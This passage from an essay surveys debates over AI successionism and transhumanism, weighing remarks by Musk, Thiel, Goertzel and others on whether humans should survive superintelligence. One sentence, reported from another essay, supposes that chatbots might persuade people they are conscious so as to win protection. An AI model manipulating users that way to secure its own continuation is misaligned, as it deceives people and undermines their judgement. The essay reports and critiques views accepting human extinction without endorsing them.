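The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", expects some people to remain human. His 2010 book *A Cosmist Manifesto* predicts that humans will increasingly merge with technology, that some will continue as humans with far more options, and that others will grow into quite new forms of intelligence. He calls unmodified people "legacy humans", which is slightly insulting because engineers use "legacy" for old software they haven't yet replaced. Goertzel still hopes for coexistence, though Torres finds that hope implausible.

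Many transhumanists are interested mainly in what technology could do for them. They want to stay healthy for centuries, remember everything they read or feel emotions that nobody has felt before. The Transhumanist Declaration, which an international group of transhumanists first drew up in 1998, supports wide personal choice about such enhancements and the wellbeing of all sentient beings, including humans. A person can hope to live to 300 without taking any position on the future of the species.

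Others see merging with machines as a way for humans to survive. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk argues that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" from AI. Alexander doubts that this would work. He points out that people have never merged with their tools, although surgeons could easily implant a sword in someone's arm. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happens in other fields, a person who merged with an AI would only slow it down. This is a good objection to merging as a way to keep up with AI, though people might still want to merge for other reasons.

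### Thiel's hesitation and Musk's bootloader

In a 2025 interview with the New York Times, the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Torres mentions the hesitation as part of the background to Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism. But when Douthat pressed him on whether the human race should survive, Thiel said "Yes" and added that he wanted us to solve our problems radically. He then talked about transforming natural human bodies into immortal ones.

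We can't infer from Thiel's pause that he wants humans to die out. He may have been working out what "the human race" meant, and a person who thinks everyone should become immortal has good reason to wonder. His "Yes" is also inconclusive, because he may have been using "human" in the broad sense that includes transformed descendants. He might be indifferent to *Homo sapiens*, or he might have been caught off guard.

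Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader for at least twelve years. According to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, he posted in August 2014 that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. In April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be true, but did not call this unfortunate. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that he had recast the warning, suggesting that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about AI safety.

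The October post need not mean that humans will disappear, because a computer keeps its bootloader for the next time it starts. It can easily sound that way, since a bootloader has done its job once the operating system is running, but Musk's later interviews are closer to the first reading. On 20 October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that humans would lose control, and that superintelligence would treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule us (Huxiu's October transcript gives the interview in Chinese). In that forecast, humans are sidelined but still alive.

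He was clearer in the December interview with Tablet. He expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but doesn't think humans should disappear. He argued that they should remain as a last safeguard, because nobody knows yet how robust digital minds will be and humans are at least resilient on Earth. He advised people who want humanity to go extinct to start with themselves and leave everyone else alone. He would most like a future like the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where friendly superintelligences look after people and help them flourish.

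So the October post doesn't show that Musk wants humans to disappear, and by December he was saying that he doesn't. But he could still help to cause that outcome without wanting it. He admitted to Isaacson that AI might threaten human survival, but said that no individual could halt the race and that he would rather take part than watch. If digital minds turned out to be robust, his argument for keeping humans as a safeguard would no longer apply, though he might still be fond of them.

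Critics who group all these remarks together miss most of the differences between them. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* finds "anti-human beliefs" among Thiel, Page, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and includes Musk's prediction that AI bots will be "more human than human". That prediction is compatible with any attitude to human survival.

| | Wants extinction | Accepts it | Is indifferent | Wants coexistence |
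|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes | | | |
| Moravec | Yes, once humans have nothing to contribute | | | |
| Faggella | Perhaps, if the successor is worthy | Yes, if the successor is worthy | | |
| Page, as others report him | | | Probably | |
| Effective accelerationism | | | Yes, going by its website | |
| Sutton | | Yes, though his argument predicts only sidelining | | |
| Yudkowsky | | Only in a case he doesn't expect | | Wants humans to survive |
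| Alexander | | Perhaps, if nobody uses force | | Undecided |
| Goertzel | | | | Yes |
| Musk in December 2026 | | | | Yes |
| Thiel | | | Possibly | Possibly |

### When everyone chooses to change

Enhancement is a hard case because it could end the species without killing anyone or even reducing the number of people. It would do so only if people replaced their biology altogether, as in uploading, or made changes that their children inherited. Brain implants aren't inherited, any more than pacemakers are, so if all 8.3 billion of us merged with machines in this way and went on having ordinary children, *Homo sapiens* would continue.

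Inherited changes could end the human species so gradually that nobody would notice, and there would be no last human or year of extinction. Suppose each generation makes a few improvements to its children's genes. Everyone can still have children with people born a century earlier or later, but after several thousand years people are too different to have children with us. Biologists call it pseudoextinction when a species disappears by evolving into another one.

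Tablet's interviewer asked Musk whether someone would still be human if gene editing had rewritten all of their DNA. Musk said they would be if they were indistinguishable from ordinary people in everyday dealings and behavioural tests. His answer suits edits that prevent disease but fits badly with transhumanist ambitions. Others could soon tell people who remembered every book they had read from ordinary people, yet most of us would still think of them as human.

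A person can want everyone to be free to enhance themselves without hoping that everyone does, though they have to accept that everyone might. Similarly, anyone who supports contraception has to accept that everyone might use it and have no children, but people don't generally consider family planning clinics pro-extinctionist.

The comparison with contraception is limited because using contraception doesn't make people more powerful than those who don't use it, whereas enhancement might. If enhanced surgeons made half as many mistakes, hospitals might stop hiring unenhanced ones, and parents who wanted their daughter to become a surgeon would have to alter her before she was born. Nobody would force the parents to do this, but their daughter would have no say. After enough decisions like this, the last unmodified people might be poor, few and dependent on enhanced people who saw no value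 in them.

Unmodified people might also last a very long time. If a tenth of them chose inheritable enhancement in each generation, and the rest had just enough children to replace themselves, the last of them would disappear after about 217 generations, or 6,500 years. If the rest had 2.3 children per couple, their number would grow by 3.5% per generation and never reach zero. An entirely voluntary process would probably leave some humans, because some people would refuse.

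We can therefore learn a lot about transhumanists by asking what they would do about people who refuse to be modified. Someone who would protect a village of unmodified humans, and give its children a fair chance in life, holds a coexistence view even if most of humanity changes beyond recognition. Samuel met a biologist who wanted to merge humans with AI and let the AI direct its own evolution and ours, but who said only a select group of people would make it through the transformation. His view is unfair but compatible with human survival if everyone else would live on as they are. If they wouldn't, he is using the word "merger" for a plan in which a very large number of people die.

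### Whether transhumanism is pro-extinctionist

In his 2023 book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, the critic Adam Kirsch compares transhumanists to environmental thinkers who want humans to disappear for nature's sake. He argues that both groups look forward to a world without us. Ćirković rejects this comparison in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), writing that most living transhumanists don't see the extinction of ordinary humanity as necessary, unavoidable or desirable.

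His main argument, drawn from biology, is that new forms of life don't have to wipe out older ones. Bacteria that can't use oxygen survived the arrival of organisms that can. Simple cells found new places to live after complex cells evolved, and birds and lizards flourished while mammals spread. He thinks people who hear that AI is the next step in evolution and conclude that it will exterminate us have misunderstood evolution.

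These examples show that succession needn't mean extinction. But Ćirković compares enormous groups of species, and *Homo sapiens* is a single species. More than 99% of the species that ever lived have died out, including most of those in the groups that survived. The Neanderthals, who lived much as our ancestors did, disappeared within several thousand years of our ancestors' arrival in Europe. Human survival would depend on how far our successors wanted the same land and energy, and whether they chose to leave us some.

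Ćirković's second defence is in tension with his first. He says that even if the transhumanist path eventually led to a world without beings like us, that world could still have our values. This may reassure someone who cares mainly about values, but to someone who wants the species to last, it sounds like Ruth's view, and it concedes that terminal extinction might be tolerable. He also quotes with approval the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that AIs will be our descendants and that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very strange ones. If successors and humans came into conflict, this would be an argument for siding with the successors. But natural selection favours genes that copy themselves, which AIs don't carry, and it is no guide to what is good.

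Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of transhumanism. Ćirković calls any thought or action transhumanist if it assumes that the human condition isn't fixed and that knowledge can improve it. That definition includes nearly everyone who approves of vaccines, so most transhumanists in this sense don't want humanity to end. Samuel uses a much narrower definition, on which transhumanists want to keep some version of humanity going, but "definitely not the current hardware". She distinguishes them from posthumanists, who want descendants that move beyond humanity altogether. Torres's charge is far more plausible against transhumanists in Samuel's sense than in Ćirković's.

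James Hughes and Eli Sennesh made a different complaint in 2023, arguing that Torres and Gebru's TESCREAL label treats a varied set of thinkers almost as a conspiracy and neglects transhumanism's long left-wing tradition. Hughes has campaigned for governments to make enhancement safe and available to everyone. People in this tradition want to improve the lives of existing humans, and many would be appalled by the biologist's select group.

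Torres replies that many people who reject AI succession still want something to supersede humanity. They object to a takeover by machines that were never human, and would prefer cyborgs, genetically engineered posthumans or uploaded minds. In the October 2026 essay on AI successionism, Torres therefore calls the term dangerously misleading, because it lets these people appear to be defending *Homo sapiens* when they only disagree about what should replace it.

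This is a useful warning, because opposing AI doesn't prove loyalty to the human species. A transhumanist who opposes Faggella may want unmodified humans gone just as much as he does. But "supersede" can mean surpass or displace, and a person who hopes that posthumans will be wiser and happier than us wants them to surpass us. Without evidence that the same person also wants them to displace us, Torres must again rely on the forecast that posthumans who surpassed us would end up displacing us.

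### How far successionism has spread

Samuel thinks successionism is becoming highly influential and doesn't consider it a fringe view. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy, attended the New York symposium. But the statistician Olle Häggström calls successionism "a minority view" and expects nearly everyone else to want humanity to survive (Häggström, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*). Samuel and Häggström could both be right, since a few dozen people can have a great deal of influence if they are building the technology.

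Attendance is weak evidence of support, though. One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool that allows humans to flourish. Faggella called him brave and joked that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". The joke suggests that Faggella knows how unusual his own views are.

The evidence about powerful supporters is also mixed. Samuel notes that the investor Marc Andreessen listed effective accelerationists among his "patron saints", but his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* says that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which a consistent successionist could hardly accept. Altman once told Verdon on social media, "you cannot outaccelerate me." He was boasting about speed, and when the AI companies argued about handover in late 2026, he spoke in favor of human control.

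*The Memetics of AI Successionism* asks why such ideas might spread whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could destroy humanity, and also want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad that machines will outdo them at everything they are proud of, and afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. A story in which AI is humanity's child and deserves to inherit the world relieves this conflict, sadness and fear, and makes heroes of builders who might otherwise feel guilty. The essay adds that AI models may also spread milder versions of the story, because a chatbot that persuades people it is conscious can win their protection.

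A commenter replied that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, since they also get to be heroes with the whole world at stake. The essayist conceded part of this and said he had similar concerns about the spread of ideas about doom. A comforting idea can still be true, but successionists who feel relieved by their own conclusion have a reason to check the argument again.

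The essay is more persuasive where it accuses successionists of defending a modest claim and then relying on a bold one. The modest claim is that some form of succession might happen one day and might even be good. The bold claim is that whatever succession we get if nobody intervenes will be good. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* accepts only the modest claim. He thinks many versions of successionism are obviously bad, but that it would be wrong to rule out every version now. Someone could hold this view and still spend a career opposing the AI companies' plans.

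Even a person who doesn't care what form intelligence takes can oppose succession. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* describes someone who values the long-term flourishing of intelligence and has no prior preference for humans. The essay argues that he should prefer humanity anyway, for reasons that don't depend on favouring his own species. If that argument works, he would side with Musk at the birthday party even though he is indifferent to humans as such.
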